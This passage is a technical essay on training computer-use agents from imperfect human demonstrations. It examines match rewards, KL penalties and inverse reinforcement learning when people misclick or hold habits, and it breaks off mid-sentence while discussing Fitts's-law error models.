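Real datasets rarely contain the same screen twice, especially when the agent's input includes the history of the task. If each screen has only one recorded action, that action is also the most common one for the screen. Cloning and match-reward training then have the same optimum, which is to reproduce every recorded action with certainty, including misclicks.

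In practice a model tends to act the same way on similar screens instead of memorising each one, so it combines the actions demonstrated on them in something like the vote. A misclick is hard to predict from the screen, so the correct clicks on similar screens usually outweigh it. A habit may be easier to predict. AgentNet's annotators worked on their own computers, so a customised toolbar could identify someone who always exports, and either method could learn her habit as the right response to that toolbar.

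The methods also respond differently to improbable labels. Suppose the recorded action is a misclick to which the current policy gives a probability of 0.1 per cent. GRPO, which compares a group of sampled actions, would include the misclick in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight. In the other groups every sample earns a reward of 0, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a group with identical rewards produces no update. Cloning responds strongly to the misclick because its loss, −log π, is largest for the most improbable labels.

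GRPO accidentally filters out some one-off slips, along with some unusual actions that were correct. It is less effective at filtering out slips the agent already makes. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of making a particular misclick, about a third of groups of eight samples include it. When only one of the eight samples matches the human's misclick, that sample gets an adjusted reward of about +2.6. When five match, each gets only about +0.8.

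The reward for a wrong click also depends on how strictly the system defines a match. *HiconAgent* (2025) adds separate scores for format, action type and value. For a click, the value score is 1 minus the distance from the recorded point. If coordinates run from 0 to 1, two menu items 25 pixels apart on a screen 1,080 pixels high are about 0.02 apart, so an agent that clicked "Add note" when the person had clicked "Add expense" would get 0.98 for position. Yang and colleagues multiply the scores for type, text and position, and count the position only if the click lands inside the target's box. Under their method, the same error would earn only a small reward for well-formed output.

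The strict rule is better when the recording is correct. When the recording contains the misclick, the strict rule gives no credit for clicking the item the person wanted, while the distance rule gives nearly full credit.

Newer systems have added language-model judges but still compare the agent's action with the human's. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that uses rules to check the action against the recorded supervision, and uses a language model to assess the reasoning only if the basic checks pass. A valid action that differs from the label would apparently fail before reaching the language model.

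### Valid actions that earn no reward

Yang and colleagues call the match reward partially verifiable. Each screen s has a set A*(s) of valid actions, which correctly advance the task, but the data contain only one of them, ã(s). Only ã(s) earns the reward, so a reward of 1 proves that an action was valid, but an action that gets 0 may also be valid. For example, the office worker's colleague who opens the built-in report gets 0 if the recording contains an export.

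Rewards for larger units of work can have the same problem. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes how rewards for reaching preset milestones can fail to credit a valid route, and proposes grouping steps by the subgoals the agent actually pursued.

Yang and colleagues then ask when a good match score predicts that the agent will complete tasks. They prove this lower bound:

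J(π) ≥ 1 − H · C(π) · (1 − M(π) − η(π))

- J(π) is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- C(π) compares how often the agent reaches a state with how often that state appears in the data. It is the largest such ratio over all steps and recorded states.
- M(π) is the match score, the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action on a recorded state.
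- η(π) is the average probability that it takes a valid action other than the recorded one.

The bracketed term is therefore the average probability of an invalid action on recorded states. The proof assumes that a task fails only if the agent takes an invalid action, and that the agent reaches only states in the data. At each step, the chance of an invalid action is at most C times the bracketed term. Summing this over H steps gives the bound.

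The bound is too loose to estimate a real agent's success rate. In the paper, the state includes the history, so each state can occur at only one step. If every task has H steps, C is at least H, even for an agent that behaves exactly like the demonstrators. For a 19-step task, the bound guarantees nothing unless less than 1/19² of actions, or about 0.3 per cent, are invalid. The same H² appears in the classic bound for cloning.

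Developers can measure M from recordings, but they can't measure η without knowing every valid action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes the recorded action 20 per cent of the time, another valid action 70 per cent and an invalid one 10 per cent. A second agent takes the recorded action 40 per cent of the time, another valid action 10 per cent and an invalid one 50 per cent. The second agent's match score is twice as high, but its success rate is 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the first.

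### Keeping the agent close to where it started

Developers commonly limit such problems by penalising the agent for moving away from a reference policy, usually the agent as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty, which is subtracted in the training objective, is a coefficient times the KL divergence between the agent's current policy and the reference. Many developers drop this penalty when the reward is fully verifiable, but Yang and colleagues argue that a match reward needs it.

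If the divergence is at most ε on every screen, the probability of any set of actions can change by at most √(ε/2). This limits how much probability can move from the recorded action to valid alternatives, so η stays more stable and M is easier to interpret. The limit doesn't in itself make the agent better, since moving probability to a valid alternative does no harm.

They also bound the growth of C by H√(2ε)/ρ, where ρ is the frequency of the rarest state in the data. This bound is of little use when states rarely repeat, because ρ is then very small. With 40,000 distinct states, H = 19 steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is above 100,000.

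Their experiments support the penalty more strongly than these bounds do. The table shows results for their 3-billion-parameter model. The AndroidControl columns give the percentage of steps on which the agent matched the recorded action, either in one try or at least once in four tries. AndroidWorld measures whether the agent completes whole tasks on an emulated phone.

| Training | AndroidControl, one try | AndroidControl, four tries | AndroidWorld |
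|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 44.5 | 64.6 | 13.0 |
| Match reward, no KL penalty | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| Match reward, coefficient 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| Match reward, coefficient 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| Match reward, coefficient 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

Every version of the match reward raised task completion well above supervised training alone, so a flawed reward can still be very useful. Without the penalty, the one-try score rose while the four-try score fell, as expected if the agent had concentrated on fewer actions. On a web test set, however, the four-try score rose even without the penalty.

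The best coefficient's lead on AndroidWorld is small. With 115 tasks, 25.2 per cent is 29 tasks and 21.7 per cent is 25.

Yang and colleagues also compared match scores with AndroidWorld results at intermediate points in training. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The published p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group, and with so few, a difference this large would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time under a standard test. Better support comes from a task where the agent only has to locate a named element, so there is normally one right answer. Scores on two test sets for this task correlated at about 0.98 without any penalty, which fits the idea that giving no credit to valid alternative actions weakens the correlation.

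The penalty probably does more to slow the loss of alternatives than to prevent it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each action by exp(reward / coefficient) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the invented example, with the cloned agent as the reference policy, even a coefficient of 0.05 would leave the built-in report with a probability of only about 0.4 per cent.

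*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in small simulated models. With a coefficient of 0.02, 99.6 per cent of outputs were valid, but their entropy fell close to zero. Real training runs stop long before the optimum, which may be why very small coefficients still help.

### Reducing the penalty for a mismatch

Yang and colleagues also weaken the updates that push the agent away from unmatched actions. They leave positive adjusted rewards alone and multiply negative ones by

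λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

Here p is the share of the sampled group that matched the recording, and λ₀ and κ are chosen for each model. When κ is positive, the reduction is greatest where few samples match. The reasoning is that an agent that rarely chooses the recorded action may be choosing other valid ones, while a mismatch from an agent that nearly always matches is more likely to be an error.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. If one sample in a group of eight matches, the other seven get about 69 per cent of their usual negative adjustment. If two match, the rest get 88 per cent, and if three or more match, the rest get the full adjustment. With the settings for the 3-billion and 7-billion models, the reduction in the negative adjustment is always less than 4 per cent for groups of eight and match scores of 1 or 0.

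The method brought modest gains on one model, which has 4 billion parameters. It raised AndroidWorld success from 39.1 to 42.6 per cent, again a difference of four tasks. Success on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks, rose from 22.2 to 24.4 per cent, averaged over four runs. On AndroidControl, the one-try score rose by 2.5 points, but the four-try score fell by 1.3.

In another comparison, on the 3-billion-parameter model, the run labelled as adaptive scaling scored 25.2 per cent on AndroidWorld, while runs with a constant λ scored 19.1 and 20.0. The adaptive run has exactly the same scores as the coefficient-0.001 run in the table above, and the paper describes runs of that kind as using the KL penalty without the scaling. If the two are the same run, the comparison shows only that a constant reduction did worse than no reduction.

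### When the recorded action is itself wrong

The definition of partial verifiability assumes that the recorded action is valid. Yang and colleagues filter their training data, but they put AndroidControl's error rate at roughly 20 per cent, so some invalid labels probably remain. Their paper doesn't extend the bound to invalid labels. The correction that follows is new and comes from repeating their proof without the assumption.

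The original proof takes the probability of a valid action to be M + η. If some recorded actions are invalid, M includes the probability of copying them. Let ξ(π) be the average probability, over recorded states, that the recorded action is invalid and the policy copies it. The probability of a valid action is then M − ξ + η. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the bound becomes

J(π) ≥ 1 − H · C(π) · (1 − M(π) − η(π) + ξ(π))

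In the extreme case, every label is wrong and the agent copies them all. M is then 1 and η is 0, so the original formula guarantees success even though all of the agent's actions are wrong. In the corrected formula, ξ is 1, so it gives no guarantee.

For scattered slips the correction is small. In the invented example, a cloned agent misclicks 5 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of the labels are misclicks, so ξ is 0.25 per cent. For the match-reward maximiser, ξ is zero. The spreadsheet habit adds nothing to ξ, because exporting still advances the task and so counts as valid. The bound covers success within the step limit and does not account for wasted steps.

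Common errors are much worse. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators skim the Lisbon email and charge the trip to sales, while 40 per cent correctly charge it to training. The match-reward maximiser always chooses sales. Its match score is 60 per cent, so the original bracket gives an invalid-action rate of 40 per cent. With ξ at 60 per cent, the corrected bracket gives the true rate of 100 per cent. A cloned agent that sampled its actions would still choose the correct cost centre 40 per cent of the time.

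Neither safeguard deals with this. The KL penalty discourages the agent from leaving the reference policy, even where that policy has already learned to choose sales. The scaling method reduces the penalty for choosing training but leaves the full reward for choosing sales.

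## Can a person's intent be recovered at all from behaviour that contains errors?

A learner can't infer what a person wants from behaviour alone, however much of it the learner sees. It also needs a model of how a person's goals lead to their behaviour, and researchers disagree about how accurate that model has to be. Recordings of computer use help because they often contain more than clicks.

### Three people who would make the same recording

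Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions, including errors. They prove that even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, recorded or not, any reward would be consistent with that behaviour, because for any reward there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces the same actions.

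Some of these explanations are very simple. For example, the office worker's click on "Add note" could be explained in three ways. Perhaps she is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for clicking "Add note" on that screen and 0 for anything else. Perhaps she is perfectly perverse and always picks the action with the lowest reward, and her reward is −1 for "Add note" and 0 for anything else. Or perhaps she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule to click "Add note" on that screen. All three predict the same click, and we can construct the same kinds of explanation for her action on every other screen.

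| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What an agent serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To make exactly the clicks she made | Always takes the best action | Repeat her clicks |
| Perverse | To make any clicks except those | Always takes the worst action | Avoid her clicks |
| Rule-following | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Ordinary | To follow the email and give her manager totals | Slips, keeps an old habit, skimmed the email | Charge training and use the built-in report |

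The reward in the rational explanation is the match reward, which counts even the misclick as something she wanted.

The explanations also differ on what counts as an error. By her own standards, the rational worker never makes one, while the perverse worker makes one at every step. So we can't tell from the recording alone which of her actions were errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour.

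### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would help recover a person's intent from behaviour, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

An explanation of the worker's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward, and applying the planner to the reward produces her actions. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces those actions. The rational, perverse and rule-following explanations are all close to this minimum, because each consists of that program plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 for the action she takes and 0 otherwise".

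The ordinary explanation is longer because it has to specify how often she slips, which habits she has kept and when she skims an email. Under a standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so one that is 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. Since all the explanations predict the same behaviour, no recording can change those odds.

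Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the ordinary explanation is much longer. They argue that describing human bias takes many separate facts, and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of it. But even if they are wrong, the ordinary explanation would only tie with the others. Its reverse, in which the worker has the opposite goals and the opposite planner, is also almost as short, because it adds only two minus signs. One could choose a programming language in which the ordinary explanation is very short, but whoever chose that language would have put the answer in by hand.

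*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, compares it with physics. When two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use to predict. But when two accounts of a person's preferences predict the same behaviour, the choice matters to an agent acting on that person's behalf, because the rational worker and the perverse worker need opposite things from the agent.

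People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others usually want and which errors they usually make. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that they can't be learned from observation alone.

Knowing how a person reasoned can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he is ahead. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell which was true, but only if they knew what each part of it meant.

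### Learning the errors from data

A learner that needs a model of the human could try to learn one. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators who moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven reward or penalty squares each. They started with six demonstrators, one that planned optimally and five that were biased. Of the biased ones, two gave too much weight to the near future, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would work, and one was underconfident. They then added a second version of each with Boltzmann noise, making twelve demonstrators.

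The learner used a neural network that imitates a planning calculation, taking a map and a reward and producing a policy. The researchers could therefore adjust the network to fit a demonstrator whose reward they knew, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward to fit the behaviour.

They assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way on every grid. This isn't enough to identify the rewards, because a person who always maximises a reward behaves just like one who always minimises its negative. So they tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids and had it infer the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that demonstrators were nearly optimal. They first trained this learner's network to copy an optimal planner, then adjusted it to fit the demonstrator while inferring the rewards.

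The assumption of near-optimality was essential. When the network started from scratch and had no known rewards, the inferred rewards led to about 3 per cent of the maximum score in one variant and −4 per cent in another.

This table gives the average score when an agent planned optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Learner's human model | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
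|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Neural planner, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Neural planner, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, nothing learned | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues judged that the drawback of using a neural network outweighed this gain. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner led to 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners.

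The full results support a narrower conclusion. The exact planner did best when demonstrators had biases but no noise. It failed badly on several noisy demonstrators, scoring under 9 per cent on two of them, and its failures closely resembled those of the neural planner that assumed optimal behaviour. The comparison did not include an exact planner that expected noise, so it doesn't show whether a simple model of slips, computed accurately, beats a learned one. The results for noisy demonstrators are more relevant to computer use, because people do slip when using computers.

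People also may not plan the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues say that people's biases probably differ from task to task. For example, knowing that the office worker distrusts one report would help little in predicting how she uses her calendar.

### How wrong can the human model be?

A learned model of the human will still be wrong in places. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which of these errors a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited data.

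A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour finds the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if the frequencies don't fit the Boltzmann formula. Occasional misclicks therefore don't stop it from finding those policies. But in the invented example where most people export to a spreadsheet, the learner concludes that exporting is best, just as it would with the match reward.

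The two methods agree because a sufficiently flexible reward can reproduce any set of frequencies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point about maximum-entropy IRL, a close relative of the Boltzmann model. Maximum-entropy IRL can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, but the reward it finds may not be the person's own, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the human model is right.

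IRL can improve on a majority vote only if the reward is restricted so that behaviour on one screen is evidence about another. For example, if the reward can depend only on the result and the number of steps, and the worker takes the short route in all the other programs, the learner has reason to treat the long export as an exception. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't cover this case, because they require a model that can explain the observed behaviour exactly.

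In the same analysis, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model can get the full ranking of policies right, including the bad ones, even if β is wrong, but it tolerates no other error in its model of the person. An agent needs the full ranking when it can't follow the best policy and has to choose between imperfect ones. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption, even if it only needs to find the best policy.

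The result about β is compatible with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating β can badly damage inference, because the result assumes unlimited data and a free choice of reward. Under those conditions, the learner can compensate for a β that is twice the true value by halving every reward. It can't do this with one short recording and a fixed list of candidate rewards.

The inferred reward is much more sensitive to errors in other parts of the model, including the discount factor, which developers often choose for convenience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the learner's discount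 factor differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

The cause is an ambiguity that exists even when the human model is correct. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour determines a reward only up to a "potential", a value attached to each state, which the person gains on entering the state and loses on leaving it. Suppose the worker gets 99 extra points for opening the spreadsheet and loses 100 for closing it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the two cancel and her behaviour doesn't change. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 values the loss at only 95, so it gains 4 points from the detour. If filing the claim is worth 1 point, the agent may open the spreadsheet just to gain those 4 points.

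A wrong belief about what the software does can cause the same problem. Suppose a menu opens on nine clicks out of ten. A reward of 1 when it opens and 0 when it doesn't averages 0.9 per click, and so does a reward of −1 when it opens and 18 when it doesn't. The person would behave the same way under both rewards, but an agent that believes the menu always opens would click it under the first and avoid it under the second.

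If the learner correctly models how the person chooses actions, recordings from several environments can help resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will transfer to new environments if the training environments differ enough in how actions change the state. But more environments can't distinguish the rational worker from the perverse one, because the two act identically in every environment.

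Skalse and Abate (2024) also consider people whose behaviour differs only slightly from the model's prediction. They prove that, for the Boltzmann model and any other model that changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny difference in behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. The simplest case is a person who is nearly indifferent between two options. If β is 1, she chooses an option 50.25 per cent of the time when it is better by 0.01 and 49.75 per cent of the time when it is worse by 0.01. A very small error in the model or the data can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

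These are worst cases, and a single bad example is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards could remove many such examples, as long as the true reward is still included. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis and examines how much misspecification developers would have to remove before they could trust the result. It also cites work showing that a wrong assumption about which options the person had can be catastrophic.

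### Large errors in theory, small ones in experiments

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove a discouraging worst case, but their experiments are encouraging. For problems with continuous actions, such as choosing any point along a line, and any finite set of recordings, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the learner's model, yet whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

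In an example from Hong and colleagues, the recording contains one action, and the person's reward depends on one number. She behaves as the learner's model predicts, except that if her number is below 0.001, she becomes a billion times more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. But the recorded action is now strong evidence that her number is below 0.001, and a learner whose model omits this exception will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the exception has to occur exactly around the recorded action.

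They then add a condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the log-probability of any action, seen as a function of the reward's parameters, must form a single peak that falls away steeply enough on all sides. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's prediction is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharp the peak is. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

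In their simulations, some demonstrators on small grids overestimated their control or thought too little about the future. Others landed a spacecraft in a video game while misjudging its engine power or still learning to fly. In each case, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the model of the demonstrator was nearly right.

Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They cloned a single policy from these landings and used it as the demonstrator. They then gave the learner a series of human models that moved step by step from near-optimal flying to the cloned policy. The reward error fell as the model got closer to the cloned policy.

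The test is easier than the general problem. The learner was given the pilot's goal of landing on a pad and had to infer only the pad's horizontal position, a number between 0 and 1. In the expense program, the equivalent learner would be given the worker's goal of filing her claim correctly and would infer only the cost centre. It would not have to consider other goals, such as making the claim fail or opening spreadsheets for enjoyment. The experiment also improved its models by moving them straight towards the right answer, which a developer who doesn't have that answer can't do.

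Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate prove that it can be disastrous. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the person's behaviour best, which excludes the potentials that cause the disastrous cases. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards with nearly identical parameters can rank policies in opposite ways.

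Both objections are sound, but they don't invalidate the experiments. Learning a whole goal from behaviour isn't feasible, but learning a few unknown details of one seems to be, even when the behaviour is imperfect. The guarantee would be of little use for computer tasks, because its limit for a wrong discount factor grows with the number of possible actions, which is enormous on a screen.

### When errors reveal what a person wants

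Errors can even make a person's goals easier to infer. Suppose a form saves drafts automatically, and a clerk who knows this never clicks "Save draft", whether or not she cares about the draft. Another clerk always overestimates the risk of a crash, so he clicks "Save draft" when he cares about the draft but not otherwise. A learner that accounts for his pessimism can infer from his clicks whether he cares about the draft, but it can't infer this for the first clerk because she behaves the same way in both cases.

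*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that errors can make a person's reward easier to infer. In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under every reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged under some rewards but swerved off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough. Watching them gave the learner about one bit of information, enough to narrow four equally likely rewards to two.

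In small random environments with 64 candidate rewards, all but one of the tested types of irrationality allowed better inference than rational behaviour did, at some strength and with enough data. It can also be proved that in some problems a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choices can in principle identify it completely. This is because a perfectly rational person always takes the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better, while a Boltzmann-rational person errs less often when more is at stake.

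For computer recordings, the benefit depends on modelling the errors correctly. People might rarely click "Delete claim" by accident because the mistake would be serious and they take care, or because the button is far from everything else. If the button's position is the reason but the learner attributes the low error rate to care, it will draw a confident but wrong conclusion about what people value.

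Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because she never considered the large distant one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

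But an approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This agrees with the experiments by Hong and colleagues, though both studies restricted the reward to a short list of plausible candidates or a few unknown numbers. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in their study, because nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check the answer.

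### What a computer recording adds

A recording of computer work often has a written instruction attached, which is the closest equivalent to the known rewards that Shah and colleagues gave their learner. If the instruction is "File the Lisbon trip and charge it to training", the learner can rule out the perverse and rule-following explanations and conclude that charging the trip to sales was an error.

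It is much safer to assume that people usually mean what they write than that they mean every click. This is still an assumption, because writing is behaviour too, and a perverse worker would write the opposite of what she wanted. Some ambiguity also remains, since instructions are short and often leave out details. An instruction that the worker wrote herself would also repeat her misreading of the email.

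A checkable end state, such as a filed claim with a date and a cost centre, also helps. If only the result can earn a reward, the learner can't assign reward to opening and closing a spreadsheet. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if the reward attaches to a single step. This holds when the software responds predictably. If a quick route sometimes fails, the discount factor still affects whether that route is better than a slow, safe one.

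Rewarding the result also makes the misclick and the undo irrelevant, and gives the spreadsheet and the built-in report the same reward if both produce the right totals. But the learner still has to decide which parts of the result matter, such as whether to count the file that the export leaves behind. A claim wrongly charged to sales also looks as finished as a correct one.

Corrections are evidence about single actions. With the values used earlier for the expense menu, the click on "Add note" favours the theory that she wanted a note by a factor of exp(β). Her later click on "Add expense" favours the expense theory by the same factor, so the two clicks cancel. The undo between them breaks the tie in favour of the expense theory, because someone who wanted a note would have kept it open. This works for any β above zero, but only if the undo stays in the data. It provides no evidence about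 the spreadsheet or the cost centre, which she never corrected, and some undos mean that a person changed her mind.

Language models can supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people share, because the models' training text contains many explanations of what people wanted and complaints about what went wrong. A model can therefore guess that someone who opens a note and closes it at once didn't want a note, and that a company wants its costs recorded in the right place. These assumptions come from human judgements in the text and not from the worker's actions, so the theorem still holds.

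But those judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which individuals changed their answers when the order of the questions changed. A language model is likely to do best on common goals. It may also misclassify a common habit, such as exporting to a spreadsheet, as a goal, and it has no information about this manager's preferences unless somebody has written them down.

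A system can also ask the person for more evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes robots that request extra demonstrations of the parts of a task they may have learned incorrectly. Such a request changes what people pay attention to, so the method assumes the same reward for the original and extra demonstrations but estimates the reliability of each set separately. The office worker could record one more claim, this time paying attention to the cost centre. If she checked the email first, she would probably choose training, and the learner could give that choice more weight than her earlier one.

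## How should a reward learner treat a misclick?

A misclick is evidence about the item the person was aiming at, which is usually close to the one she hit. To use that evidence, a learner needs a model of where people's clicks land as well as a model of what they value. The Boltzmann model covers only what they value, but researchers in human-computer interaction have measured where clicks land. The person's next action, especially an undo, often shows what she meant to click.

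### What one costly slip does to the Boltzmann model

Suppose the data contain 100 choices between "Add expense" and "Add note", and 100 choices between "Save" and "Delete". Everyone wants to add an expense and to save. Opening a note by mistake loses 1 point, and deleting loses 10. Both pairs of buttons have the same size and spacing, so people hit the wrong button at the same rate in each pair, once per 100 clicks.

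If nobody had clicked "Delete", the best-fitting β for all 200 clicks would be 4.6, and the model would correctly predict that 1 per cent of people open a note. But at that β, the click on "Delete" has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Including that click lowers the best-fitting β to 2.1 for every person and every step, and the model then predicts that 11 per cent of people open a note.

The learner could instead keep β at 4.6 and change the reward. The best-fitting reward then gives deleting a 1-point penalty, the same as opening a note, because people do both equally often. An agent trained on that reward would delete things far too readily.

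Assuming a lower β, as Ghosal and colleagues advise, reduces the damage from a slip like this, but it also makes the 198 correct clicks less informative to the learner.

### A separate term for slips

The usual remedy is a mixture, in which a person follows the Boltzmann model most of the time and slips with a small probability ε:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) · P_Boltzmann(a | s) + ε · N(a | s)

The noise distribution N(a | s) gives the probability that a slip produces action a on screen s, and it doesn't depend on the reward. In the example, suppose ε is 1 per cent and every slip lands on the wrong button. With a high β, the model then predicts one wrong click in 100 for both pairs, and the penalty for deleting can stay at 10.

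The mixture also limits how much evidence a single click can provide. At β = 5, the office worker's click on "Add note" was 148 times as likely if she wanted a note as if she wanted to file an expense. If she slips on 5 per cent of clicks, and half of those slips land on the item below her target, the ratio falls to about 30, and increasing β cannot raise it above 38.

The learner can also calculate the probability that each step was a slip by dividing the second term of the formula by the whole formula. Steps that are probably slips then have little influence on the reward, while the others keep nearly all of theirs.

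However, this protection discards some of the information that Chan and colleagues found errors can reveal. A learner that attributes the clicks on "Delete" to noise can no longer use their rarity to infer how bad deleting is, which loses useful information if the clicks are rare because people take care to avoid the button.

### Learning which actions to distrust

Shah and colleagues list sparse noise among the human biases that researchers had already built into IRL, citing *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014). Noise is sparse when most actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong, which is a fair description of misclicks.

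Zheng and colleagues replace the shared β in the Boltzmann formula with a separate reliability α, between 0 and 1, for each recorded action, rather than adding a noise term. An action with α near 1 counts fully as evidence about the reward. At α = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the reward, so the recorded one provides no evidence.

The reliabilities are unknown in advance, so the learner needs a prior that makes most of them close to 1 but allows a few near 0. Zheng and colleagues write α = exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−k|γ|) for a constant k. It has a sharp peak at γ = 0, where α is 1, and long tails. A γ of 2 brings α down to about 0.02. A normal distribution has thinner tails, so it makes such values less likely, and a wild action keeps some of its influence.

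The algorithm alternates between two steps until the reward stops changing:

1. Using the current reward, estimate how reliable each action was. An action that makes little sense under that reward gets a low α.
2. Using those reliabilities, estimate the reward again, giving less weight to the unreliable actions.

The first step has no exact solution, so the algorithm approximates it by sampling. This took fewer than 80 samples on average, and the estimates usually settled within ten rounds.

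Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated grids where every square had a random cost. They made 10 per cent of the routes unreliable, with an average α of 0.1, and gave the rest an average of 0.9. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL, which treats every action as equally reliable, and more accurately than a version with a normal prior. It was also better at identifying the unreliable routes. The simulation generated errors using the method's own formula, which gave the method an advantage.

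The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trips over about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. In the training data, 10 per cent of the trips were made without a passenger or were obvious detours. The method was again the best at picking out these odd trips, and its reward gave the best predictions of normal trips that weren't in the training data. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so this test couldn't show whether the learned reward was correct.

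These results are encouraging for computer recordings, but neither experiment tested the equivalent of a misclick. Both used one reliability value for a whole route instead of one per action. A taxi driver looking for passengers also has a different goal from one carrying them, so the odd trips were closer to goal errors than to slips.

The method also estimates reliability only from how well an action fits the inferred reward, so it can discount a clever shortcut that few people know. It has no information about the screen, so it treats a click on the wrong button the same whether that button is next to the right one or on the far side of the window.

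### Where a missed click lands

Fitts's law, from 1954, predicts how long a person takes to point at a target:

T = a + b · log₂(A/W + 1)

A is the distance to the target and W is its width in the direction of movement. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The law assumes that people work at a pace where they miss about 4 per cent of the time.

Wobbrock, Cutrell and colleagues (2008), in *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law*, used the law to predict errors. If someone moves faster than it predicts, the law can be run backwards to find the wider target that would suit her speed. Her clicks will spread over that wider area, in a normal distribution around the centre of the real target, and those that fall outside the real target are misses. The probability of a miss is

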